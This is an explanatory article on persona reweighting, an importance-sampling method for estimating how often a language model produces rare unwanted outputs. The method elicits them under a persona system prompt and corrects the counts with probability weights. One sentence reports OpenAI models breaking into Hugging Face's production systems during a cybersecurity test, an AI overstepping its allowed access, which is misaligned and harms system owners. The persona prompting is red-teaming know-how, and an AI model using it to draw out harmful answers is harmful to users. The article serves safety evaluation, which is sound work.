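# Estimating how often a language model does something rare by sampling under a persona prompt and reweighting

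## The problem of measuring behaviour that almost never appears

Persona reweighting is a statistical method for estimating how often a language model does something it rarely does. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give partly random answers, so the same question can get many different replies. A few may be unwanted, such as an insult or a working recipe for fraud. If such a reply turns up once in a hundred thousand tries, a tester who makes a thousand tries will almost certainly miss it. With persona reweighting, the tester tells the model to play a character who readily gives such replies, collects a batch of them, and weights each one by how much less likely the model was to write it out of character.

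### How a response gets its probability

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of text, often about three-quarters of an English word long. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function that takes in a string of words and returns a probability for every token that could come next. To write a response, the software computes those probabilities for the text so far, draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats. It stops when it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

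Each draw depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole response is a product with one factor per token. Write c for the text that the model received before it began, and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the response y. Then

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(y_T | c, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. A reply of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁵. Such a reply is ordinary, but the model will probably never write it again word for word. Testers therefore care about the total probability of a large class of replies, and rarely about the probability of a single one. The single probabilities are still important to the method, because anyone who can read the model's token probabilities can compute the product for any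 text, including text that the model wrote under different instructions.

Those instructions usually sit in the system prompt, a piece of text that the developer sends to the model along with every query. The system prompt is part of c, which appears in every factor of the product. If the developer replaces "You are a helpful assistant" with "You are a bitter bartender who swears at his customers", the probability of every token in the reply changes, even when the user's question stays the same. These changes multiply, so small ones can have a large effect. If the bartender prompt makes each token of a particular 200-token reply 5% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 17,000 times more probable. A persona prompt is a system prompt, like the bartender's, that gives the model a character, role or instruction that makes some behaviour more likely.

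### The default rate, and what counts as a hit

The rate at which a model does something is defined only for a fixed context. The default context consists of the system prompt (or the lack of one), the user's message and the decoding settings, which are the rules the software uses to choose each token from the model's probabilities. The main setting is temperature. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures increasingly favour the most likely tokens. At the extreme, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the most likely token, so the model either shows the behaviour every time on a given message or never does. A rate measured at one temperature therefore doesn't carry over to another.

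One also has to define the behaviour. The target behaviour, S, is the set of all responses that a stated test counts as showing it, and a sampled response in S is a hit. The test can be as simple as a text pattern. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson et al., 2026), a benchmark for methods of finding rare outputs, uses patterns that catch, for example, a profane word or a Chinese character. The test can also be another language model acting as a judge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and used its judge model, which grades each answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. Answers graded 0.75 or above counted as harmful. A threshold of 1 would have made S smaller, and the rates could only have stayed the same or dropped.

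The default rate, p(S), is the probability that one response from the default context is a hit. It is the sum of p(y | c), the product above, over every response y in S.

The accuracy of the test matters more here than in ordinary evaluation. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would be excellent by most standards, but if the true rate of the behaviour is 1 in 100,000, it will produce about ten false hits for every real one. Matching text patterns avoids this problem but works only for behaviours that a pattern can define.

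### Why counting takes so long

The obvious way to estimate p(S) is naive sampling: draw n responses in the default context, count the hits, divide by n. There is nothing wrong with this in principle. The average over many repetitions of the experiment is exactly p(S). The trouble is how far a single experiment strays from the average. The number of hits follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a very lopsided coin, and the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate, is

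√((1 − p(S)) / (n·p(S))) ≈ 1/√(n·p(S)) when p(S) is small.

The quantity n·p(S) is the expected number of hits, and the relative error depends almost entirely on how many hits the tester collects. A relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits. One hit takes 1/p(S) draws on average, so at a rate of 1 in 100,000 the tester needs about 10 million draws to get 100 hits.

| Default rate p(S) | Draws for 10% relative error | Chance of no hit at all in 10,000 draws |
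|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 99% |

The last column is more worrying in practice, because 10,000 draws for a single message is far more than most evaluations use, and Angell and colleagues found models that look safe when sampled once but give a harmful answer somewhere in 10,000 samples. A tester who sees no hits can't conclude that the rate is zero. By a standard rule of thumb, no hits in n draws means, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean responses, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

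Accepting a less accurate estimate reduces the number of samples needed, but that number is still large. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a rate near 1 in 100,000 takes around a million samples. That would yield about ten hits and a relative error of roughly 30%, which is enough to learn the order of magnitude.

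Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses for each of 20 user messages, a billion in all, to get reliable reference values for scoring methods that need less compute. With that many responses per message, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still give about 500 hits and a relative error under 5%. This was feasible because they chose Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, cut off its responses at 50 tokens, and checked them with text patterns. They could also search the same responses for all seven of their behaviours, so the number of responses needed grew only with the number of messages. Even so, 32 of their 140 combinations of message and behaviour yielded fewer than 500 hits. It is hard to imagine doing this as a routine check for a large model that writes page-long answers, with a second model judging each one. Ten million draws for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests would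 come to more than 3 billion responses.

### Small rates and very large numbers

A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 answers may not be worth measuring in a model with a few hundred users, but in a widely used model it can occur thousands of times a day. Using OpenAI's own records, Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion messages a day to ChatGPT on consumer plans in June 2025. If 1 answer in 100,000 were bad, ChatGPT would give about 26,000 bad answers every day, and at 1 in a million it would still give 2,600.

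The volume today is probably higher. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025 and has more than 1.2 billion as of December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). If the average user still sent as many messages as in mid-2025, the daily count would now be around 4.5 billion. This estimate may be low, since people tend to use ChatGPT more often over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). For some behaviours, the daily count hardly matters because one occurrence is bad enough. Xun and colleagues give the example of OpenAI models that broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

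### Random outputs and random inputs

The arithmetic above hides an assumption. It multiplies a rate by the number of messages, as if every message carried the same risk, whereas p(S) belongs to one default context with one particular user message in it. Two different questions are in play, and it is easy to slide from one to the other:

- For this fixed message, how often does the model's random choice of tokens lead to the behaviour?
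- Across the messages that people send, how often does one come along that triggers it?

In a hypothetical example, model A has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to any message, while model B always gives a harmful answer to one message in a million and a safe answer to the rest. At 2.6 billion messages a day, both produce about 2,600 harmful answers a day. A tester who sends each model a long stream of different messages, one try each, can't tell them apart. But a tester who picks one ordinary message and sends it ten million times will get about ten harmful answers from model A and, almost surely, none from model B.

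Persona reweighting, in its basic form, estimates the rate for a fixed message. It would give the right answer for model A on any message. For model B it would return zero on nearly all messages, which would be correct but rather misleading about what happens after release. Real models presumably fall somewhere between the two. Angell and colleagues, who draw the same distinction, point out that most earlier work varied the inputs and took only one or a few outputs for each. They instead estimated a rate for each request. But they also found that innocent rewording of a request can shift its rate by several orders of magnitude, and they conclude that an estimate for one request is a poor guide to how a model will behave in deployment. Estimating the rate across all traffic requires averaging p(S) over messages, and that average may depend heavily on a few messages that nobody thought to include.

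Xun and colleagues note that a second language model could play the user, so that its message and the reply can be treated as a single random text. The rate then accounts for the randomness in both, but it is only as realistic as the simulated user.

### Sampling where the behaviour is common

For a fixed message, the difficulty is a shortage of hits. A persona prompt is an easy way to get more of them, since it takes only a paragraph of text and no training. Statisticians call the distribution one samples from the proposal, q, which here is the same model under the persona prompt. The hit rate, q(S), is the probability that a response drawn from q is a hit. At a hit rate of 10%, a thousand draws give about 100 hits. Getting that many at a default rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about ten million draws.

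The persona prompt makes hits more common than they are by default, and the second half of the method corrects for that. For every hit, the tester computes the probability of that exact text both with the persona prompt and in the default context. A reply that the model is 100,000 times less likely to write by default counts as one hundred-thousandth of a hit. Whether 100 of these hits give as good an estimate as 100 hits sampled in the default context depends on how closely they resemble what the model would have written by default.

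This approach is much older than language models. Around 1950, physicists using random simulation (the Monte Carlo method) to study radiation shields found that hardly any simulated particles got through a thick shield. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and others steered the particles toward the far side and gave each one a weight that corrected for the steering. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it has been a standard tool for studying rare events ever since.

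Without the correction, the hit rate under the persona can't serve as even a rough sign of the danger. Xun and colleagues require a hit rate of at least 10% from every method they test, so on their rarest behaviours, any method that qualifies produces the behaviour at least about 10,000 times as often as the model does by default. Dividing by a fixed factor doesn't recover the default rate, because the factor depends on the persona, the message and the model. A milder bartender might swear in 10% of replies and a nastier one in 90%, while p(S) stays the same. Two models could both swear in 40% of replies under the same persona and have default rates that differ a thousandfold, since the hit rate depends heavily on how well a model follows instructions. The hit rate isn't even an upper bound on the default rate, because a badly written persona can make the behaviour rarer.

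The persona prompt may also produce the wrong kind of hit. The bartender persona swears at the customer, whereas the default model, on the rare occasions it swears, may be quoting a song lyric the user asked about. Both replies contain profanity, so a plain count gives them equal weight, even though the default model might write the second kind a million times more often than the first.

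## Recovering the default rate from persona samples

The importance weight of a response is its probability in the default context divided by its probability under the persona prompt, w(y) = p(y)/q(y). The bartender's insult has a tiny weight and the quoted song lyric has a far larger one, so if a batch of persona samples contains both, the lyric will account for nearly all of the estimate.

### The procedure

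The tester fixes the default context, writes a persona prompt, chooses a number of draws n, and works through six steps.

1. Sample n responses to the user's message with the persona prompt in place. For each response, store the tokens and the log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) with which the software drew each one.
2. Run the test for the behaviour on every response and mark it as a hit or a miss.
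3. For each hit, feed the model the default context followed by the hit's own tokens, and read off the log-probability of each token. The model writes nothing new here, and because the whole response already exists, one pass over it gives all the probabilities.
4. At each token, subtract the persona log-probability from the default one, and add up the differences.
5. Exponentiate the sum to get the weight.
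6. Add up the weights of all the hits and divide by n.

As a formula,

p̂(S) = (1/n) × Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · 1[yᵢ ∈ S], where log w(y) = Σₜ [log p(yₜ | earlier tokens) − log q(yₜ | earlier tokens)]

and 1[y ∈ S] equals 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

The logarithms are there for a practical reason: the probability of a 200-token reply is often too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent.

Step 6 is the easiest to get wrong. The divisor is the total number of draws, including misses. Dividing by the number of hits gives their average weight, which estimates p(S)/q(S) instead of p(S). At a hit rate of 20%, that result is five times too high.

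Misses don't need to be scored in the default context, because their terms are zero whatever their weights. In their benchmark, Xun and colleagues count each response generated and each response scored as one inference, and getting the persona probability of a freshly sampled response adds none. A thousand draws with 200 hits therefore take 1,200 inferences.

### Why the average equals the default rate

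Take one draw y from the persona. Its expected contribution to the sum is

E_q[w(y) · 1[y ∈ S]] = Σ_{y ∈ S} q(y) × p(y)/q(y)

= Σ_{y ∈ S} p(y) = p(S).

The persona's probability cancels because the weight scales down anything the persona writes too often by exactly the same factor. Each draw has expectation p(S), so the average of n draws does too, for any n, which means the estimator is unbiased. The proof assumes almost nothing about the persona, so it holds for a terrible persona prompt as well as a good one. The quality of the prompt does affect how far a single experiment's estimate is likely to be from p(S).

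### A worked example

Suppose the software cuts responses off after two tokens, and exactly one two-token response counts as a hit. Its tokens have probabilities 0.001 and 0.01 in the default context, and 0.5 and 0.4 under the persona.

| | First token | Second token | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Persona probability | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ratio | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.00005 |
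| Log-ratio | −6.21 | −3.69 | −9.90 |

The default rate is 1 in 100,000, and the persona produces the hit in one draw out of five. In 1,000 draws the tester should see about 200 hits, each with a weight of 0.00005. If the count is exactly 200, the estimate is 200 × 0.00005 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which equals the default rate.

The number of hits is the only random quantity here. Its standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 12.6, so the relative error is about 6%. Naive sampling would need around 250 hits for the same precision, which takes about 25 million draws at 1 hit per 100,000. Sampling under the persona takes 1,200 inferences, about 20,000 times fewer.

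The example makes the method look better than it usually would, because S contains a single response and every hit therefore has the same weight. Real behaviours can take an enormous number of forms with very different weights, and the differences tend to grow with the length of the response. The tester then estimates the standard error from the data, as the standard deviation of the n terms (zeros included) divided by √n. This estimate is unreliable if the sampled weights are unrepresentative.

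### Which responses the persona must be able to write

The cancellation in the proof fails if q(y) is zero, because the persona then never produces y and no weight can make up for its absence. Importance sampling therefore has a support condition. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero.

Published versions of the condition differ in strictness. Angell and colleagues require the proposal to give positive probability to every response that the default model can write. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires a support at least as large as the model's. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) requires only that q(y) be positive for every hit with positive default probability. This weaker condition is enough for estimating p(S), because the proof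 sums only over S. For example, a bartender persona that could never write a polite weather report would still be a valid proposal for measuring profanity, as long as it could write every profane reply that the default model could.

If the persona prompt gives zero probability to some hits that the model can produce by default, the estimate is too low on average. Its expected value is p(S) minus the default probability of those hits.

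A persona prompt automatically satisfies the condition when the software samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, because the softmax, the final step of the computation, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero, whatever the prompt. This guarantee is weak, since a hit that the persona would write once in 10³⁰ draws satisfies the condition but will never appear in a sample in practice.

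### Decoding settings

Decoding settings change the distribution the model computes, so the estimator must use p and q as they are after those changes. Two common settings, top-k and top-p sampling, remove the less likely tokens and rescale the probabilities of the rest. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives the standard definitions, in which top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold.

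Either cut can break the support condition when applied to the persona's samples. Under the bartender prompt, the opening words of a courteous answer about a song may be so unlikely that a top-p threshold of 0.95 removes them. The tester then collects plenty of insults but never sees profanity in a song lyric, the kind the default model is most likely to produce.

The same problem comes up in reinforcement learning, where developers often sample responses from one version of a model and use them to train another. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. One applies the sampler's cut to the second model too, and the other removes the cuts by sampling with temperature 1, top-p 1 and no top-k limit. Only the second works here, because applying the persona's cut to the default model would give the rate for a different model, one that can't produce any token that is unlikely under the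 bartender persona.

A top-k or top-p cut can also make the weights wrong for responses that can still be sampled. Some software samples from the rescaled probabilities but reports the original ones. For a token kept by a top-k cut, the original probability divided by the rescaled one equals the total original probability of the kept tokens (*Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the kept tokens hold 95% of the probability at every step, using the original values makes q too small by a factor of 0.95 per token, so the weight of a 50-token response is 13 times too large. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, list this among the causes of mismatch between sampling and training software. Their solution is to have the sampler report the probabilities it actually sampled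 from.

The tester has more freedom in choosing the temperature. Any temperature above zero leaves every token possible, so the tester may run the persona at 0.8 or 1.2 if the stored log-probabilities reflect that temperature. Greedy decoding breaks the condition because it allows only one response and gives every other hit zero probability.

The default rate p(S) is defined under the deployed product's sampling settings, so the tester has to apply the same settings when scoring responses. If the product uses top-p 0.95, it can't produce a hit containing a token outside that cutoff, so the hit's default probability and weight are both exactly zero. To check whether a token falls within the cutoff, the tester needs the probabilities of the tokens ranked above it as well as its own.

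A lower default temperature can change the result drastically. In the worked example, suppose that at each step a single other token holds all the remaining probability. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token's probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in a million, and the second's from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, so the default rate falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 10 billion. Both Angell and colleagues and Xun and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so their rates could be far from those of a product that runs the same model at a lower temperature.

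The default context is used only to score the samples, so a tester can score one batch of persona samples under several temperatures or default system prompts and get an estimate for each without sampling again. The sampling errors of these estimates are correlated because the estimates all use the same hits.

### Scoring the same response twice

Both probabilities must refer to exactly the same event, and there are several ways to miss this.

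The special token that ends a response is part of the response, and its probability may differ between the persona and default contexts. Suppose the model ends its reply after a certain sentence with probability 0.9 under a curt persona, but with probability 0.3 by default. Leaving the end token out of the sum of log-probabilities would make the weight three times too large. If the software cut the response off at a length limit, there is no end token to score.

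For some text patterns, such as a banned word, a response counts as a hit once the pattern appears, whatever follows. The tester can then stop adding log-ratios at the token that completes the pattern. The estimate stays unbiased because the probability of a partial response already includes every way of continuing it, and stopping early removes the noise that later tokens would have added. This shortcut doesn't work with a judge model that reads the whole answer, since a later sentence can change the verdict.

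The same text can correspond to several token sequences. For example, a model might write "unhappy" as one token or as "un" followed by "happy". If the tester saves the response as text and the scoring software splits it into tokens again, the result may be a sequence the model didn't write, with a different probability, and this can happen without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues recommend passing on the token IDs, the numbers that identify tokens in the vocabulary, instead of the text. The tester should take particular care at the start of the response, where a leading space or line break can merge with the formatting around the user's message.

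#### When two programs disagree about the same model

Fast sampling programs such as vLLM and general-purpose ones such as Hugging Face Transformers can assign different probabilities to identical tokens from the same model. Most of the evidence for this mismatch comes from reinforcement learning, where developers commonly sample with a fast program and compute training updates with a general-purpose one.

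*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the gap on small Qwen3 models. The average difference in log-probability was small, but the largest were close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7 in a single token's probability. In one sentence from Qwen3-8B, the two programs' probabilities matched closely at most positions, but at one position the most likely token differed.

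*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the disagreement to differences in numerical precision, in the low-level routines that do the calculations, and in the order of additions. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The number of responses the software processes together can change that order.

The effect on a rate estimate depends on whether the errors tend to have the same sign. An error of 0.001 per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 0.5 over 500 tokens and makes the weight 65% too large. If the signs are random, the typical total is about 0.02, which is negligible. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that numerical disagreement alone could make training collapse, but training feeds each error into the next update,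 and estimating a rate does not. The mismatch is probably a minor error compared with the spread of the weights when responses are short, but it is worth checking when they are long.

The check takes little compute. The tester uses the scoring program to rescore some of the persona samples under the same persona prompt, then compares each response's total log probability with the one stored at sampling. The two should match. If they differ by 0.1, the response's weight is off by about 10%.

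The simplest solution is to sample and score with the same program at the same precision. Where that isn't possible, higher precision helps. *FP8-RL* (2026) cites evidence that rounding errors in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, build up as a response grows, and that using the more precise FP16 format in both programs substantially reduces the divergence. The mismatch study made the two sets of log-probabilities match exactly by using identical model code and routines that add numbers in a fixed order, though such routines are somewhat slower.

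### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Textbooks offer a second estimator, the self-normalised one. It replaces the divisor n with the sum of all the weights, misses included:

p̂_SN(S) = Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · 1[yᵢ ∈ S] / Σᵢ w(yᵢ).

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n is sound in general. The average weight has expectation 1 as long as the persona can write everything the default model can, so the two divisors should nearly agree for large n. Statisticians need this self-normalised version when they know p only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels. It also keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, which the plain estimator doesn't guarantee. But language models supply complete probabilities, so the first reason doesn't apply, and the self-normalised version is usually a poor choice for rare behaviours.

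This ratio estimate is biased, because the expected value of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the expected values. With a single draw (n = 1), the weight cancels, and the estimate is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Its expected value is therefore q(S), the persona's hit rate, which the weights were supposed to correct. The bias disappears as n grows, but with a persona prompt this may take an impractical number of draws.

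The denominator is to blame. Nearly all of the default model's probability lies in ordinary, harmless responses, so the sum of the weights comes close to n only if ordinary responses appear in the sample. A good persona hardly ever writes them. The worked example shows the effect once the misses have some numbers of their own (and, for simplicity, equal weights within each group):

| Kind of response | Default probability | Persona probability | Weight |
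|---|---|---|---|
| The hit | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| A miss written in character | 0.00099 | 0.7999 | about 0.0012 |
| An ordinary reply | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 9,990 |

In about 90% of experiments with 1,000 draws, no ordinary reply appears. The 200 hits then contribute 0.01 to the sum of the weights and the 800 misses about 0.99. The self-normalised estimate is 0.01/1.00, or 1 in 100, which is a thousand times too high. In another 9% of experiments, exactly one ordinary reply appears, the sum jumps to nearly 10,000, and the estimate falls to 1 in a million, which is ten times too low. The plain estimator gives about 1 in 100,000 in both cases because it ignores the weights of misses. To reduce the denominator's error to 10%, the tester would need about 100 ordinary replies, and so about a million persona draws.

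A larger share of default-style responses in the sample would help, and one way to get it is to mix the persona with the default model. But even with the best possible proposal, which puts half of its draws on hits and half on misses, the self-normalised estimator has a relative error of about 2/√n, or 6% at 1,000 draws. The plain estimator has no error under its ideal proposal.

Self-normalisation is appropriate when the tester wants to know, for example, what fraction of the default model's profane replies are quotations. This fraction depends on the behaviour posterior, the distribution of the default model's responses given that they are hits, whose normalising constant p(S) is unknown. The natural estimate divides the total weight of the quoting hits by the total weight of all hits. Ordinary replies enter neither sum, so their absence from the sample does not affect the estimate. Xun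 and colleagues use a self-normalised average over hits as one of their scores for comparing candidate persona prompts.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer. Write r for the reasoning and a for the answer. If the judge reads only the answer, it is tempting to weight only the answer, but Angell and colleagues give the correct form as

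w(r, a) = p(r, a | c) / q(r, a | c),

with the reasoning tokens in both probabilities. The probability of an answer alone is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum.

If a tester scores only the answer tokens and treats the sampled reasoning as context, the average is an unbiased estimate of how often the default model would misbehave when given the persona's reasoning, rather than its own. This rate could be several orders of magnitude too high if, for example, the conclusion "the customer deserves an insult" appears in half of the persona's samples but only one in a million of the default model's.

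The correct formula has another drawback, because each token of reasoning adds a factor to the weight and can increase the spread of the weights. A hundred-token answer after 5,000 tokens of reasoning has a weight with 5,100 factors. Angell and colleagues propose the formula as future work and ran their experiments on models without reasoning. Xun and colleagues switched the reasoning off.

### Conversations with a simulated user

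With a second language model playing the user, the estimator also extends to conversations of several turns. In the version that Angell and colleagues suggest, this simulator writes each user message from the conversation so far. If c₁, …, c_m are the user's messages and x₁, …, x_m the model's replies, the weight of the whole conversation is

w = Πₖ p(xₖ | c₁, x₁, …, cₖ) / q(xₖ | c₁, x₁, …, cₖ), for k from 1 to m.

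The formula leaves out the probabilities of the user's messages because they cancel. The simulator receives the same conversation and follows the same rules whether or not the assistant has a persona prompt, so these probabilities are the same in the numerator and the denominator. If the judge marks a three-turn conversation as a hit and its replies have weights of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, the conversation counts as 0.001 of a hit.

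The cancellation requires the simulator to have the same instructions with and without the persona. If the tester shows it the persona prompt, or tells it to provoke the assistant during sampling only, the user's messages follow a different distribution and need their own weights. Responses from software tools the model calls, such as a file system or search engine, also cancel if they depend only on what the model does.

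### What access the method needs

The tester must be able to set the system prompt, sample with known decoding settings, and obtain two log-probabilities for every hit, one under the persona prompt and one in the default context. The first comes with the sample if the software reports the log-probabilities of the tokens it generates. The second is harder to get because the model didn't write the response in the default context, so the software must accept a finished response and return the probability of each of its tokens.

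None of this is an obstacle for models with downloadable weights, since both vLLM and Transformers can score supplied tokens. But the estimator doesn't need the weights. Angell and colleagues needed them because they changed the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They suggest that future methods might need only next-token probabilities and prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with text the tester chooses. Sampling under a persona prompt is one such method.

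With a commercial model, the calculation is easiest if the provider's interface returns log-probabilities for supplied text. If it returns them only for newly generated text, the tester gets each hit's probability under the persona prompt but not under the default. A slow workaround is possible if the interface also allows prefilling and lists the most likely next tokens. The tester starts the default model's reply with the first t tokens of the hit, requests one more token, looks up the hit's actual next token in the list, and repeats this for every position. For 200 hits of 50 tokens each, this takes 10,000 short requests.

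The list may contain only the top 20 or so candidates, and the token that turns a reply into a hit often has a very low probability under the default model. If that token is missing from the list, its probability is unknown, but it can't exceed that of the last token listed. Using the last token's probability instead makes the weight too large, so the estimate leans high, which is better for a safety test than an estimate that leans low.

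If the provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, an outside tester has no such workaround and can't compute the weight. The provider could still do the scoring on its own machines and share two totals per response, without revealing the model's parameters or its reasoning.

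## Why the estimate becomes noisy when persona and default diverge

The estimator is right on average, but a single estimate can be far from the default rate. The size of the error depends on how often the persona produces hits and how closely those hits resemble the default model's.

### Comparing two sets of hits

The behaviour posterior gives each hit the probability p_S(y) = p(y)/p(S), its share of all the default model's hits. The persona's hits have the distribution q_S(y) = q(y)/q(S). Write r(y) for the ratio p_S(y)/q_S(y). If r(y) is 90, the response takes up 90 times as large a share of the default model's hits as of the persona's. Substituting these definitions into the importance weight gives

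w(y) = [p(S)/q(S)] × r(y).

The weights of the hits are therefore r times a constant. The noise comes from differences among the weights, so tiny weights do not by themselves make the estimate noisy.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence averages the logarithm of r. Forward KL, KL(p_S‖q_S), is the average of ln r over the default model's hits, and it is large when the persona rarely writes what the default model typically writes. Reverse KL, KL(q_S‖p_S), is the average of −ln r over the persona's hits, and it is large when the persona writes things the default model almost never would. Both are measured in nats and are zero only when the two distributions are identical.

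The chi-square divergence, χ²(p_S‖q_S), is the variance of r over the persona's hits, where r always has a mean of 1. The mean of r over the default model's hits is 1 + χ²(p_S‖q_S).

A more familiar measure, total variation, is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It can't exceed 1, so it is a poor guide here. Suppose quotations make up 90% of the default model's profane replies. Total variation is 0.89 if quotations make up 1% of the persona's profane replies and 0.90 if they make up one in a billion, although the second persona would be useless in practice. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives minimum sample sizes from several such measures and gets sharper bounds from KL and chi-square than from total variation.

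### The variance of one draw

The mean contribution of a draw is p(S), as the last section showed, and the mean of its square is

E_q[w(y)² · 1[y ∈ S]] = q(S) × [p(S)/q(S)]² × E_{q_S}[r(y)²]

= p(S)² × (1 + χ²)/q(S).

The last step holds because averaging r² over the persona's hits is the same as averaging r over the default model's. Subtracting the squared mean and dividing by p(S)² leaves

relative variance per draw = (1 + χ²(p_S‖q_S))/q(S) − 1.

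Dividing this by n and taking the square root gives the relative error of an estimate from n draws. In the last section's worked example, χ² was 0 because all hits had the same weight, and the formula gives the same error of about 6%.

Yang and colleagues split the same quantity into event scarcity, (1 − q(S))/q(S), and weight dispersion, χ²/q(S). Event scarcity is the ordinary noise in the number of hits. Weight dispersion is the noise added by hits of the wrong kind, and a high hit rate can't make up for much of it. To illustrate, we compare two bartender personas. We assume for simplicity that profane replies are either quotations or insults, and that within each kind the personas write just what the default model would.

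| | Default model | Nasty bartender | Mild bartender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| Quotations among the hits | 90% | 1% | 50% |
| Insults among the hits | 10% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 + χ² | 1 | 81 | 1.64 |
| Relative variance per draw | about 100,000 | 89 | 15.4 |
| Draws for 10% relative error | 10 million | 8,900 | 1,540 |

The nasty bartender persona swears nine times as often as the mild one but needs almost six times as many draws for the same precision. This means 154 hits from the mild persona give about as much precision as 8,000 from the nasty one. Sampling under either persona is still far better than naive sampling, because even the nasty one occasionally quotes a lyric.

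Misses enter the formula only through the hit rate, however odd they are. An identity in Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, expresses the same separation for KL:

KL(p_S‖q) = KL(p_S‖q_S) − ln q(S).

The left side compares the default model's hits with everything the persona writes. It is the sum of a term for how much the two models' hits differ and a penalty for how often the persona misses. The content of the misses doesn't affect it.

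### When naive sampling does better

Naive sampling has a relative variance of 1/p(S) − 1 per draw, so the persona needs fewer draws only if

(1 + χ²)/q(S) < 1/p(S), or equivalently 1 + χ² < q(S)/p(S).

The ratio q(S)/p(S) is how many times more common the persona makes the behaviour. For the nasty bartender it is 90,000, well above the 1 + χ² of 81. If quotations made up only one in a billion of that persona's hits, 1 + χ² would be about 810 million, and by this measure the tester would do better without a persona.

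By the formula for w, the same condition holds when the average importance weight over the *default model's* hits is below 1. A single kind of hit that the persona makes much less likely can push this average above 1. Suppose the persona makes 999 out of every 1,000 default hits a thousand times more likely and the remaining one 2,000 times less likely. That one hit brings the average weight to about 2, so naive sampling has the lower variance.

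The comparison so far counts draws. If we include the scoring of hits, a persona draw takes at most twice as much compute as a naive one, which rarely matters when the other factors are in the thousands.

### How small token differences add up

To estimate how fast the weights spread out as responses get longer, suppose that the log-weights among the persona's hits are roughly normal and that each token independently adds 0.05 to their variance. This is a mild disagreement, in which the persona's and the default's probabilities for a typical token differ by about 25%, apart from any shift that all hits share.

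If ln r is normal with variance σ² over the persona's hits, its mean must be −σ²/2, because r averages 1. The mean of r² is then e^(−σ² + 2σ²) = e^(σ²), which equals 1 + χ². The forward KL is σ²/2.

| Tokens | Variance of the log-weight | 1 + χ² | Forward KL | e^KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 12 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 150 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 200 | 10 | 22,000 | 5 | 150 |
| 400 | 20 | 490 million | 10 | 22,000 |

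A response eight times as long raises the loss factor 1 + χ² from 12 to 490 million. If the behavior appears in 50% of persona samples and 1 in 100,000 default samples, reweighted persona sampling has higher variance than naive sampling once responses exceed about 216 tokens, which is fairly short for a chatbot answer.

These figures rest on assumptions that real responses violate, so the actual loss can be larger or smaller. Tokens are not independent, because a persona's tone persists through a reply. A response that is slightly too rude at the start is probably too rude later as well. If every pair of tokens had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance at 400 tokens would be about 100 instead of 20. But the persona's influence can also fade as the reply continues. Once a reply has become a rant, the default model may continue it much as the persona would, so the later tokens add little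 to the variance. If the persona influenced only the first 20 tokens, the loss factor would stop growing at e, about 2.7, however long the response. Composition, which lets the default model finish a reply that the persona began, relies on this effect.

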